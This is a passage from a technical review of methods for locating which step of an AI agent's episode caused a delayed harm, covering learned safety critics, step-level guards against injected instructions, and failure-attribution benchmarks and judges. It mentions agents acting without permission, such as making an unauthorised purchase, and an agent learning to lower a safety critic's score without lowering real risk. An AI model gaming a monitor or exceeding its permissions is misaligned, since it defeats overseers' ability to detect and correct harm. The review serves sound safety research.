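A factor near 1 means the step added little evidence of a violation, and a factor near 0 means the probability fell sharply at that step. A recurrent network computes the factors from the actions and states so far. It outputs a distribution for each factor instead of a single number, and the trainer requests labels for the episodes where the total is most uncertain relative to its size.

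The label $\psi$ is 1 for an acceptable episode and 0 for a violation. If $\hat p$ is the product of the factors up to the labelled point, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for a yes-or-no label:

$$-\psi \log \hat p - (1-\psi)\log(1-\hat p)$$

No factor can exceed 1, so the estimated probability can never rise. This assumes that later actions cannot undo a violation.

To train the policy, Low and colleagues turn each factor into a cost, $-\log f_k$. They keep the average total cost per episode below $-\log 0.9$, about 0.105, to ensure that at least 90% of episodes are acceptable. This limit is stricter than the 90% target requires. They cap the cost of a step at 7 for numerical stability. If every harmed server episode contained one step at the cap and no other costs, the limit would allow harm in only 1.5% of episodes instead of 10%.

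### Results on 12 control tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks, such as running under a speed limit or circling without crossing a boundary. Each step outside the rules counted as one hidden violation, and an episode was acceptable if it had no more than 25. The table shows the number of tasks where the average violation count over eight training runs met that limit.

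| Method | What it knows | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID | True costs and the limit | 11 of 12 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | True costs and the limit | 7 of 12 |
| RLSF | The limit | 7 of 8 |
| Simple estimator of costs and limit | Neither | 5 of 12 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 12 of 12 |

TraCeS usually paid for this with some reward. On the four-legged Ant task, it earned 2,885 against 3,313 for PPO-Lagrangian.

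For these results, the trainer supplied more than one label per episode. TraCeS received a label every 20 steps in eight of the tasks and every 5 steps in the other four, which showed roughly when each violation happened. When Low and colleagues gave only a single label at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, the average cost stayed within the limit on two of four tasks. It slightly exceeded the limit on a third, at 26.6, and reached 50.8 on the fourth, a running robot called HalfCheetah. End-of-episode labels can therefore be enough, but they are much less reliable than a few intermediate labels.

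Low and colleagues also tried human labels on HalfCheetah, where a person judged whether the robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes per training run, 66.7% of test episodes passed under their method, compared with 50.0% under RLSF. The person judged only 30 test episodes per method, so the difference is uncertain.

The learned costs typically peaked near the step where the hidden total crossed 25, which shows that TraCeS can identify when a violation happens. But the cost added at that step is no larger than each of the 25 units before it, so the peak does not show how responsibility for the violation is divided among the steps.

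### Differences and logarithms give different answers

As with GraphHCA, the scoring formula matters even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose a critic predicts the chance of a safe ending at each step of a server episode that ends in harm. RCI would use the differences between successive predictions, while TraCeS's cost formula would use the logarithms of their ratios.

| Step | Chance of a safe ending | Difference | Logarithmic cost, capped at 7 |
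|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Direct run | 0.2 to 0 | 0.2 | 7 |

The edit gets 75% of the blame under the first formula and 17% under the second. The blame that the logarithmic formula gives the last step depends mostly on how certain the critic is that harm has occurred. If the critic's final prediction were 0.05 instead of 0, the two steps would get equal blame. At 0.001, the direct run would get almost four times as much as the edit, even though the episode is the same.

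A logarithm is a reasonable choice for TraCeS because it turns a product into a sum, which standard algorithms can limit. But it is a misleading measure of how much each step contributed to the harm.

### "Not yet harmed" and "will end unharmed"

TraCeS predicts whether a violation has already happened, not the chance that the episode will end safely. The two probabilities are very different in the steps between a cause and its delayed harm.

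| Point in the server episode | Not yet harmed | Will end unharmed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.8 |
| After the bad edit | 1 | 0.2 |
| After a direct run | 0 | 0 |
| After a dry run and repair | 1 | 1 |

No data are missing until step 17, so an ideal TraCeS estimator gives the bad edit a factor of 1 and assigns the entire cost to the direct run.

Using only end-of-episode labels doesn't change this. The network has to set the edit's factor before it sees what the agent does at step 17. In a fifth of the episodes with the bad edit, the agent then does a dry run and the label is safe. The product can reach 1 in those episodes only if the edit's factor is 1, and the network can still fit the harmed episodes by giving the direct run a factor of 0. Training on these near misses therefore puts no blame on the edit. If the agent never did a dry run, the labels would fit equally well with all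 the blame on the edit, all on the direct run, or any split between them. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as a useful substitute for the hidden ones, not as a recovery of them.

The policy-training algorithm can still assign blame to the edit because it has its own critic, which predicts the future cost from each situation. If every direct run after a bad edit has a cost of 7, and we ignore discounting, the expected future cost is 1.4 before the edit and 5.6 after it. The edit raises it by 4.2 and the direct run by another 1.4, the correct ratio of three to one. TraCeS therefore converts a whole-episode label into a cost at the harm step, and the second critic has to attribute that cost to its cause. This works only if the second critic can distinguish a faulty configuration from a sound one. In the robot tasks, it received the current state and a summary of the episode so far,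 which the recurrent network compresses into very few numbers.

### When the agent reverts its own mistake

Suppose the agent makes the bad edit at step 4, notices the mistake at step 10 and restores the old configuration. The repair raises the chance of a safe ending from 0.2 to 1. A critic that scores each step by how much it lowers that chance gives the repair a score of −0.8. TraCeS can't give it a negative score, because that would require a factor above 1.

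This loss is minor if a violation means that data are gone. The edit and the repair both have zero cost, and the second critic can still learn that the repair lowers the expected future cost.

The no-undo assumption becomes a serious problem if the trainer tries to attribute the harm to step 4 by counting a faulty configuration as the violation. The episode then stays unacceptable even after the agent repairs the file. The agent receives the same penalty whether or not it makes the repair, so the safety signal gives it no reason to do so, and any reward for finishing quickly gives it a reason not to.

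The no-undo assumption fails if the labeller accepts repaired episodes as safe. Suppose the agent repairs every bad edit, and each of these episodes has two labels: unsafe after the edit and safe at the end. Because the safety estimate can't rise, the best fit is 0.5 at both points, so the critic rates a broken configuration and a repaired one as equally risky. The assumption is sound for permanent deletion. But an agent can usually restore configuration files, permissions and scheduled jobs before they do damage, and in those cases the assumption discourages repairs, which a trainer would want to encourage.

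### TRACES: scoring the transcripts of language-model agents

*TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a different method with almost the same name, works on language-model agents. It predicts from each prefix whether the episode will eventually count as unsafe, which is the prediction needed for delayed harm. Its training data contain one label per episode.

TRACES runs the transcript through a second language model, called the observer, and records the observer's internal activations at each of the agent's actions. A small network learns eight recurring patterns in these activations, without using the safety labels. A recurrent network then reads the activations, the strength of each pattern and the change since the previous step, and outputs a risk score $q_t$ between 0 and 1. The observer isn't trained, so training the other networks takes minutes on one A100 chip once the activations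 are stored.

Li and colleagues tested TRACES on ATBench, a set of 1,000 simulated agent episodes with about nine turns each, and on another benchmark, ASSEBench. With an 8-billion-parameter observer, it classified 85.5% of complete ATBench episodes correctly, compared with 82.5% for the best alternative, a language model fine-tuned to judge transcripts.

TRACES's lead was much larger on unfinished episodes. Li and colleagues measured how often a random unsafe episode scored higher than a random safe one, averaged over points from 20% to 80% of the way through. Guessing would give 50%. The best alternative reached 62.9%, and TRACES reached 82.2% with a 4-billion-parameter observer. This is good evidence that the scores contain early information about risk. But the test compares different episodes, so a critic could do well by detecting which kinds of task tend to end badly, without identifying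 the step that made an episode dangerous.

The individual cases are mixed. In one episode, the score jumped when the agent stored personal information in a customer database, four actions before it made a purchase without permission. In another, the agent read an equipment identifier from a video thumbnail and used it, unchecked, to update a heating and cooling system's configuration. The score stayed low until the update. That failure closely resembles the server task, because the danger came from an ordinary earlier step whose result the agent later relied on.

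### How the training losses can delay the blame

Without step labels, Li and colleagues had to decide what the score should be in the middle of an unsafe episode. They combine three losses:

- The first compares the final score with the episode's label.
- The second pushes every score in a safe episode towards 0. In an unsafe episode it pushes scores towards 1, but with no weight on the earliest steps and increasing weight later.
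- The third penalises the critic if a later score in an unsafe episode is not higher than an earlier one by a set margin.

The weight in the second loss is

$$w_t = \left[\frac{t/T - \rho}{1-\rho}\right]_+^{\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\rho$ is the fraction of the episode after which unsafe labels begin to count, $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight grows, and the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero.

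These losses are based on the assumption that evidence of danger accumulates, but in the server task the harm probability jumps to 0.8 at step 4 and stays there until step 17. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1. For the first ten steps, only labels from episodes that ended safely, including the near misses, contribute to the second loss. After a bad edit, the score that minimises this loss is therefore 0 up to step 10, jumps to 0.59 at step 11 and rises to 0.90 by step 16. A trainer who penalised each rise in the score would penalise step 11 most, where the agent only reads a log.

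A real network would smooth out this jump, and the third loss would change the numbers. But the third loss also requires a rise between two points even if nothing relevant happened between them, so both losses tend to shift blame to later steps.

The second and third losses do make TRACES a better alarm. Without the second loss, the early-ranking result of the 8-billion-parameter version on ATBench fell from 77.9% to 71.0%, and without the third it fell to 74.3%. Li and colleagues also tried giving every prefix the label of its episode. With unlimited data, this method would produce the harm probability. In practice it raised far too many alarms, and only 56.6% of its early warnings were correct, compared with 75.9% for the full method. With 600 training episodes, the full method's built-in expectation about timing evidently helped more than it hurt. A score that rises a few steps late can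 still work as an alarm, but it isn't good enough for a trainer looking for the causal step.

### Training an agent on the scores

Li and colleagues also used TRACES to train an agent, which makes this one of the few tests of a learned safety score as a training signal for a language model. Their benchmarks consist of recorded transcripts with no working tools, so they could not let the agent act and observe the consequences. They did the following instead:

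1. They took up to 200 prefixes from recorded episodes, 60% of them from unsafe ones, at early, middle and late points.
2. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, proposed several next actions for each prefix.
3. TRACES scored the episode with each proposed action added.
4. The action with the lowest risk became the preferred answer and the one with the highest risk became the rejected answer, provided that the gap was large enough.
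5. They trained Qwen3-4B on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged one new action per model on prefixes that the training had not used.

| Model | Average judged risk | Actions judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.265 | 22% |
| Trained on the transcript judge's scores | 0.259 | 20% |
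| Trained on TRACES scores | 0.236 | 18% |

The improvement of four percentage points is small. If the test prefixes came from the same pool of at most 200, it corresponds to eight actions or fewer. No action was carried out, so the study measures what another model rated as risky. A judge that missed the broad deletion pattern would approve the bad edit.

The study's design is more encouraging than its results. All the proposed actions for a prefix come at the same step, so any upward drift in the score over the episode affects them equally, and the comparison mostly avoids the timing problem. It also compares actions within one situation, as the definition of the advantage requires. For delayed harm, a trainer would still need a critic whose score changes after a bad edit at step 4, before any consequence is visible.

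### Critics trained on step labels and forecasts

Other developers avoid dividing an episode's label among its steps by labelling individual steps instead. Their models are guards, which check an action before the agent carries it out, but a developer could also use the scores as penalties in training.

*JANUS* trains a guard to forecast what happens next in an agent episode. Xiong and colleagues simulated episodes and cut them at important decisions. GPT-5.5 labelled each of the 75,180 resulting prefixes as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and summarised what happened next. The guard writes its own summary of the likely future, then uses it to judge the prefix. In training, half of the reward for a forecast depends on its similarity to the recorded future and half on whether it led to correct judgements.

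On the planning benchmark LPS-Bench, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 84% to 7.5%, while the best competing guard reduced it only to 32.3%. Forecasting contributed to this result, because a version trained without it reduced the rate only to 21.1%. The guard was much less effective when it was given only the start of each episode. The rate was 49.8% with the first quarter and 27.9% with the first half, so much of the danger in these tasks evidently became recognisable only later.

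*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its training data from matched episodes. A generator writes an unsafe episode with one designated risky action. It then keeps everything before that action and writes two safe versions, one where the agent refuses and one where the agent finds a safe way to continue. It also writes a separate harmless task that uses the same tools, so that the guard can't learn to treat certain tools as dangerous in themselves.

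The matched versions differ at a single decision, so the surrounding context can't explain the difference in labels. A causal score needs this comparison. However, the generator decides which action is unsafe, and nobody measures the action's consequences. The generator also keeps only plans with exactly one unsafe turning point, so the data leave out harm that builds up through several small mistakes.

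StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, judged 84.8% of single actions correctly across two benchmarks, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which test agents against hidden malicious instructions, it reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, completion of harmless tasks fell much further, from 70.9% to 52.8%.

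False alarms matter more when the score is used as a penalty. In one set of tests, StepGuard accepted 78.4% of safe examples, even after Zheng and colleagues gave extra weight to whichever class it judged less accurately. At that rate, it would wrongly penalise about four of the 18 harmless steps in a server episode. Uniform spreading penalises all 18, but only in harmed episodes, and those penalties cancel out on average. A guard that consistently misjudges a harmless command would penalise it in safe episodes too, and more data would not correct the error.

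*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to judge, for each tool call, whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is connected to an attack, and whether the action is safe. Each judgment counts for a third of the reward. On AgentDojo transcripts, the guard judged 91.7% of steps correctly, compared with 55.7% for GPT-4o. When the agent received the guard's explanation instead of being stopped, harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and completion of ordinary tasks under attack improved by about 10%.

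These labels concern malicious users and injected instructions. The bad server edit involves neither, so the answers to the first two questions would give no warning. Mou and colleagues' guard also classified only 56.6% of complete ATBench episodes correctly in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, which is further evidence of this training's limits.

*StepSafe* notes that rewarding a monitor once for a whole run can create a credit assignment problem in the monitor's own training. Training on separate prefixes, each with its own label, avoids this problem.

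### Why a good predictor can miss the cause

A critic's score can change because the risk changed or because the critic received new information about a risk that was already there. Suppose the agent edits a deletion pattern at step 4, and the critic can't recognise when a pattern is too broad. After the edit, it still predicts a harm probability of 0.2, the average over good and bad edits. At step 12 the agent reads a log that lists the folders covered by the cleanup. If customer data are on the list, the prediction rises to 0.8, and otherwise it falls to 0. These predictions are excellent given what the critic can recognise. But if each step is scored by the change in prediction, a bad edit gets 0 and reading the log that reveals it gets 0.6.

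The errors at the log reading cancel over many episodes, because a quarter of them add 0.6 and the rest subtract 0.2. But averaging does not restore the missing penalty on the edit, so a trainer who used only the change at each step would never teach the agent to edit more carefully.

RCI's requirement that the costs add up to the label offers a way around this. The trainer can give each step the sum of all costs from that step to the end:

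$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\tilde c_k = C - \hat C(h_{t-1})$$

Here $C$ is the episode's label, and the right side is that label minus the critic's prediction just before the step. The prediction is now only a baseline, so its errors add noise but don't bias the average update. In this example, the bad edit gets 0.8 if harm follows and −0.2 if a dry run catches it, an average of 0.6. However, harmless steps get noisy penalties again. A trainer therefore has to choose between using the critic's step scores, which are less noisy but can miss a cause entirely, and using the critic only as a baseline.

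Critics can also learn associations that have nothing to do with the agent's choices. Gelo and colleagues say that RCI captures statistical rather than causal links, so it identifies risky situations instead of hazardous actions. One of TRACES's eight patterns appeared mostly when a simulated tool returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on regardless. Of the episodes where this pattern was strongest, 96.7% were unsafe, although the agent could choose only how to respond to the page. TRACES also gave a high score to the first step of a safe episode in which the user had asked for a test with invented customer data, probably because the task involved access keys and changes to a customer database.

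Comparing different actions from the same situation removes many of these associations. StepGuard's matched episodes and FACT's critic, which is trained on the results of real forks, both use this comparison. Neither Low and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compare their step scores with harm rates measured by replay, so how well those scores locate a delayed cause is still unknown.

Even an accurate critic becomes outdated as the agent changes. If the server agent learns to do a dry run nine times out of ten, the probability of harm after a bad edit falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and a critic trained on the old episodes would overestimate the risk eightfold. Low and colleagues retrain their estimator on new labels throughout training. RCI works from a fixed set of recordings, so the costs it assigns still describe the agents that produced those recordings. The agent may also learn to lower a fixed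 critic's score without lowering the risk.

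## Can a language model find the causal step by reading the transcript?

A developer can give the finished transcript to a general-purpose language model and ask which step was at fault, instead of training a critic. This is by far the cheapest method. Shen and colleagues needed about 331 continuations to analyse one failure by replay, but paid only about four dollars for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to read 57 transcripts, 20 of them three times. The model can also work backward from the harm. In the server task, it could start from the missing customer data, find the command that deleted the data, and then look for the earlier configuration that specified what to delete.

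### Accuracy since 2025

Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failures by teams of agents, was an early test of whether a language model can find the causal step by reading the log. Zhang and colleagues had a model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop at the first mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On the longer logs, which came from a hand-built team of agents, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

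Later methods improved on this mainly by organising the log before judging it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, which divides the log into subtasks, writes down what each should have achieved, and works backwards from the failure. CHIEF found the exact step in 29.3% of the hand-built team's failures and 52.0% of the others. It does not blame a step if the agent later corrected the error. That suits debugging, but a trainer who used this rule would learn nothing from a bad edit that a dry run caught.

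*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that step accuracy on Who&When did not rise consistently with model size. On logs from the hand-built team, commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

Long episodes are much harder. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures from five sets of tasks, including software repair, travel planning and web use. The episodes average 156 steps, and typically 48 more steps follow the faulty one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, five existing methods found the exact faulty step in 30.4% to 36.4% of Who&When failures but in only 2.8% to 13.2% of LongRCA Bench failures. The tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole gap.

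One of the episodes resembles a delayed harm. At step 73, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered a two-night stay. The wrong total remained through all the later planning and checking, even when a check corrected another part of the budget.

The team's own method, RCTA, identified the exact step only 24.1% of the time. It summarises the log in segments, uses the summaries to choose suspicious steps, and retrieves their original text. It then looks up the instruction each step was carrying out and checks whether the error was already there. This is the right check for a delayed harm, because the step that does the damage often results from an earlier mistake.

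### Where the reference answers come from

Who&When and LongRCA Bench score judges against causal steps labelled by people. Three experts spent 84 hours on the Who&When logs and settled their doubts by discussion. For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer science students labelled the episodes. When two students independently labelled the same episode, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts resolved the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 episodes. The final labels are probably better than a single student's, but no judge could realistically match them all.

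Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Who&When Pro* by creating the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), they injected an error at one step of a successful episode and kept the result only if the episode then failed. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known faulty step.

The episodes average only 7.5 steps, however, so they provide little evidence about long delays. Injected errors can also leave traces that give away their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset, from an agent that plays text games, the agent's reasoning disappears after the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. The outcome can also change by chance. Suppose a developer injected a harmless slip at step 2 of a safe server episode and let the agent choose every later step again. A fifth of such reruns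 would end in harm, and the benchmark would record step 2 as the cause.

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses similar labels to train a judge:

1. It collects successful and failed episodes from six agent frameworks on six datasets.
2. In failed episodes, it corrects steps to find the one whose correction leads to success.
3. In successful episodes, it injects a fault and keeps the episode if it then fails.
4. Reinforcement learning trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting 2,000 or so labelled episodes, with rewards for locating the error.

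The trained judge needs only the transcript, so the developer runs replays once to produce the training labels instead of for every new failure. But these labels, like the results of other correction tests, don't measure how much a step raised the risk.

### Wrong answers tend to come too late

For a trainer who wants to penalise the cause of a delayed harm, whether a judge picks a step too early or too late matters as much as how often it is wrong. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) measured the direction of these errors on RootSE, their set of 102 failed software tasks averaging about 52 steps. Two developers independently marked the first step at which the agent settled on a wrong approach, and a third person resolved the remaining disagreements.

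The tool TrajAudit first reads the failing test and guesses which phase went wrong. It then reads the transcript with most of the software's output hidden, revealing the output of individual steps as needed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it found the exact step in 52.0% of cases, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods.

When TrajAudit was wrong, its answer came after the annotated step 81% of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. In the server episode, an answer 13 steps late would name the cleanup command instead of the bad edit.

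Early mistakes were the hardest to find. Depending on the judge model, accuracy was 19% to 26% when the annotated step was in the first fifth of the episode, compared with 54% to 57% when it was near the middle. *TrajAudit* suggests that this is partly because every step after an early mistake builds on the same error, so the transcript shows no change from good work to bad. It also suggests that a flawed plan may leave no concrete evidence until the agent writes it into code, so the judge picks that later step.

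The bad server edit is easier to find in one respect, because the faulty pattern is in the transcript from the moment the agent writes it. But nothing looks wrong for the next 12 steps, and the deletion at step 17 stands out much more than the edit.

### Replaying the steps that judges named

All these scores compare a judge's answer with another judgement. Shen and colleagues instead compared judges' answers with replay results, using the 47 failed software repairs for which they had measured the chance of success along the episode. Four OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, read each transcript and named the earliest wrong step or reported no mistake. The prompt didn't tell them whether the repair had worked. The researchers then estimated the chance of success just before and just after each named step, with at least 16 continuations on each side. The measurements for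 these 47 failures took 15,576 continuations.

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step, where the chance of success fell most. In 26 answers, the judge found no mistake. The other answers named steps both before and after the decisive step, and 43 named a step after the point of no return. The last column of the table gives the number of named steps that caused no measured fall in the chance of success when the researchers tested them.

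| Reader | Before the decisive step | At it | After it, before the repair was lost | After the point of no return | "No mistake" | No fall at the named step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 21 of 36 |
| o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 26 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 9 of 12 |
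| Human | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 of 10 |

The four main judges together named 162 steps. The chance of success did not fall at 107 of them (66%), and it fell by 0.2 or more at only nine.

In one episode, the agent was repairing Requests, a Python library for web requests. At step 24 it decided that a security change in Python explained the bug, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test this idea. The success rate fell from 6 of 16 continuations before step 25 to 2 of 24 after it. The two GPT-6 judges named step 24. GPT-5.5 and o3 named step 35, where the agent put the idea into the code, but the repair was already lost by step 29. In the Matplotlib repair, a file search at step 6 ended the agent's chances of success, but three judges named step 17 and o3 named step 49, a test run that passed.

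The last two rows of the table come from a smaller test on 30 of the failures. Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a background in software engineering read the transcripts as plain pages, without knowing the outcomes. They were much more cautious than the GPT-6 judges about reporting mistakes. In ten successful episodes mixed in with the failures, each GPT-6 judge reported a mistake in eight, the person in one and Claude in none. But the person was hardly better than the GPT-6 judges at finding the decisive step. Of the person's 23 labels, 2 were on that step and 10 were after the point of no return.

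#### Restarting the agent at a judge's label

Shen and colleagues also asked whether the labels could help an agent recover. A controller could abandon a failing attempt and start again with the remaining steps. They calculated the average success rate on the affected tasks if the controller restarted at various points:

| When the controller restarts | All attempts | Failed attempts only |
|---|---|---|
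| Never | 0.44 | 0 |
| When replay shows that a fresh start is clearly better | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| At the step GPT-6.1 Sol named | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| At the step GPT-6 Astra named | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| At the step GPT-5.5 named | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| At the step o3 named | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Always after step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Across all attempts, every judge made the results worse. The researchers tested the replay-based rule with 240 real restarts, of which 39% succeeded. They had predicted 45%, and 26% would have succeeded by continuing from the same points.

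This is a good argument against letting a judge interrupt a working agent, but it is weaker evidence about how well a judge assigns blame. The GPT-6 judges did worse mostly because they restarted attempts that would have succeeded, and the calculation assumes that the replay-based rule never does this. A trainer looking for the cause of a known harm has only failed attempts to examine. On those, restarting at a GPT-6 label did slightly better than the replay-based rule, and restarting after step 10 did best, because an early restart leaves more steps for the new attempt.

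#### How far the result reaches

Only 7 of 188 answers (less than 4%) hit the decisive step, partly because the replay is noisy. In simulations, Shen and colleagues' search identified the exact worst step only 28% of the time, so even a perfect judge would often have disagreed with it. Still, the observed rate is well below 28%.

The tests at the named steps are stronger evidence because they don't depend on locating the worst step, but they are noisy too. If a step lowered the chance of success from 0.35 to 0.25, an estimate from 16 continuations on each side of the step would show no fall about a third of the time. Most of the 47 failures consisted of several small losses, so some of the 66% were probably real losses too small to detect.

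The judges' task also differed slightly from replay because they looked for a step that was wrong given the evidence at the time, while replay measures how much worse the step was than the agent's usual behaviour. A mistake that the agent makes almost every time could be obvious to a judge but score very low in replay. A policy-gradient penalty needs the replay measure, but a developer deciding what to fix might find the judge's answer more useful.

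The failures came from only 21 tasks, one benchmark and one agent program. All four main judges came from the same company, and the two GPT-6 models gave the same answer on 52 of 57 transcripts, so they hardly count as separate opinions. Only one human annotated the transcripts. Results were similar on 60 failures by a second, weaker agent from the same model family: 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step, and 63% of the tested labels showed no fall. None of the episodes involved a safety harm.

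### Scoring judges without another judge

If a benchmark's reference answers are judgements, a high score shows that a model agrees with the annotators, which may not mean that it finds causes. Shen and colleagues ranked nine methods of choosing a step twice, once by agreement with other judges and once by how much of the drop in the chance of success occurred near the chosen step. The small model GPT-6 Luna came first on agreement but fourth on the second measure. A judge trained to reproduce annotators' labels would also learn any habit the annotators had of blaming the step where a mistake becomes visible.

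Their second measure, value captured, gives partial credit. For a chosen step $m$ and a tolerance of $k$ steps, it is

$$VC_k(m) = \frac{\max\big(0,\ V(h_{m-1-k}) - V(h_{m+k})\big)}{V(h_0) - V(h_T)}$$

where $V$ is the chance of success after a given history. With the chance of a safe ending in place of success and no tolerance, a judge of the harmed server episode would score 0.75 for naming the bad edit, 0.25 for the direct run and zero for anything else. An exact-match score would treat the direct run as no better than reading a log. With a tolerance of one step, the GPT-6 judges captured 16% of the loss on average, the human 14% and a random step 4%. So the labels do carry some information about where the chances were lost, though not much.

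RootSE's annotators tested some of their labels by replaying 30 random episodes. They corrected the step they had marked and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. This supports the labels, but they didn't try corrections at other steps, which might have worked just as well. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a judge by whether acting on its diagnosis changes the outcome more than a placebo at the same step, and uses no model judge in the scoring. The paper points out that an effective intervention need not be at the earliest cause. In the server example, advice to do a dry run would score well at step 17 even if the earliest cause came before it.

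### Safety failures under ordinary instructions

Most benchmarks for locating mistakes use episodes where the agent failed its task, not ones where it caused harm. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers harm under ordinary conditions, where the user's request is harmless and nobody attacks the agent. For example, an agent that reschedules a meeting might skip checking the recipient and send private notes to the wrong person. Of its 596 episodes, 430 contain at least one risky step.

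A language model wrote most of the episodes. For each one, it started from a safe episode, changed one to three steps into errors, and rewrote the transcript to fit. Three people reviewed each candidate, and the team kept only those all three accepted. The other 60 episodes reconstruct patterns from safety audits of office agents.

The results below are for the synthetic episodes. The F1 score combines the share of real problems that a judge finds with the share of its reported problems that are real. A perfect score is 100. The human evaluators had trained on the same guidelines as the annotators but had not seen the answers.

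| Task | Best model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the episode is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name the exact type of failure | 36.7 | 73.2 |

An answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the marked one. In an episode of average length, that window covers 7 of 24 steps, so the models' accuracy at finding the exact step must be lower than the figures in the table. Letting the models reason for longer made them only slightly better at locating the steps, and sometimes made them worse at deciding whether the episode was unsafe.

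The team also truncated unsafe episodes just after the first risky action and mixed them with unfinished safe ones. For the server agent, the cut would come right after the bad edit, when a judge can see the faulty pattern but no damage. The best F1 score for telling the two kinds of episode apart fell to 64.4, and the models labeled too many episodes safe. The drop suggests that the models get much of their evidence from later steps. A trainer can wait for that evidence, but it may also draw the judge's attention to those later steps.

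*HINTBench* shows that locating a safety failure is much harder than noticing one, even without an attacker. Its reference answer is the step where the generator put the error. Nobody ran the tools or measured the probability of harm, so the benchmark can't show whether judges find the step that raised the risk most.

### FAULT: training an agent on its own diagnoses

A judge might still be useful if it only proposes faulty steps and the outcomes of many episodes decide how much each kind of error matters. FAULT, the method of Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, divides the work this way:

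1. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol reads episodes by the agent and lists the errors, with a type, a step number and an exact quotation for each. A program discards any entry whose quotation doesn't appear at that step.
2. The agent's own model learns to write these lists. From then on, it diagnoses its own episodes, knowing how each one ended.
3. The trainer compares successful and failed attempts at the same task to estimate a price for each type of error. Types that are more common in failures get higher prices, and types with no link to failure get a price of zero.
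4. The prices determine a total penalty for the episode, which the trainer divides among the steps with errors.
5. The trainer subtracts each step's share from the final reward, then calculates advantages much as GiGPO does.

The total penalty $P$ and the share $\delta_t$ of step $t$ are

$$P = \lambda \min\Big(1,\ \sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T}\Big), \qquad \delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

where $w_k$ is the price of error type $k$, $n_k$ is the number of such errors, $T$ is the number of steps, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $h_t$ is the combined price of the errors at step $t$. The trainer doesn't apply the policy gradient to the text of the diagnosis, so the agent gets no direct reward for reporting fewer errors.

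In the server example, suppose the diagnosis lists two errors, the bad edit that introduced the broad pattern and the direct run without a dry run first. Every harmed episode contains both, but only 6% of safe episodes contain the bad edit, while 75% contain a direct run, so the edit would get the larger penalty. The penalties could therefore correct a judge that reports both steps but cannot tell which matters more. FAULT would also penalise the bad edit in a near miss, which ends safely. In its ALFWorld training, it penalised steps in about 62% of successful episodes.

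Some of FAULT's features suit delayed harm less well. The formula uses the rate of errors per step, so a single serious mistake counts for less in a longer episode. If the edit had a weight of 1 and the direct run 0.3, their total penalty would be 6.5% of the maximum in a 20-step episode and 1.3% in a 100-step one. The final reward still applies equally to every step, so harmless steps in episodes that end in harm would keep most of their undeserved penalty. Setting the weights also requires groups that contain both harmful and harmless episodes. If 1% of episodes ended in harm, FAULT's batches of 16 tasks with eight attempts each would contain about one such group per update.

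#### Results and the placement of the penalty

Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. All the runs in the table started from the model that had learned to write diagnoses.

| Method | ALFWorld, up to 30 steps | WebShop score, up to 15 steps | Search questions, up to 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
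| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

FAULT gained most on the longest tasks and lost slightly on the shortest. On WebShop, it trained on partial scores, an advantage the other two did not have. Much of the gain also comes from learning to write diagnoses, which by itself raised plain GRPO from 49.3% to 71.6% on ALFWorld.

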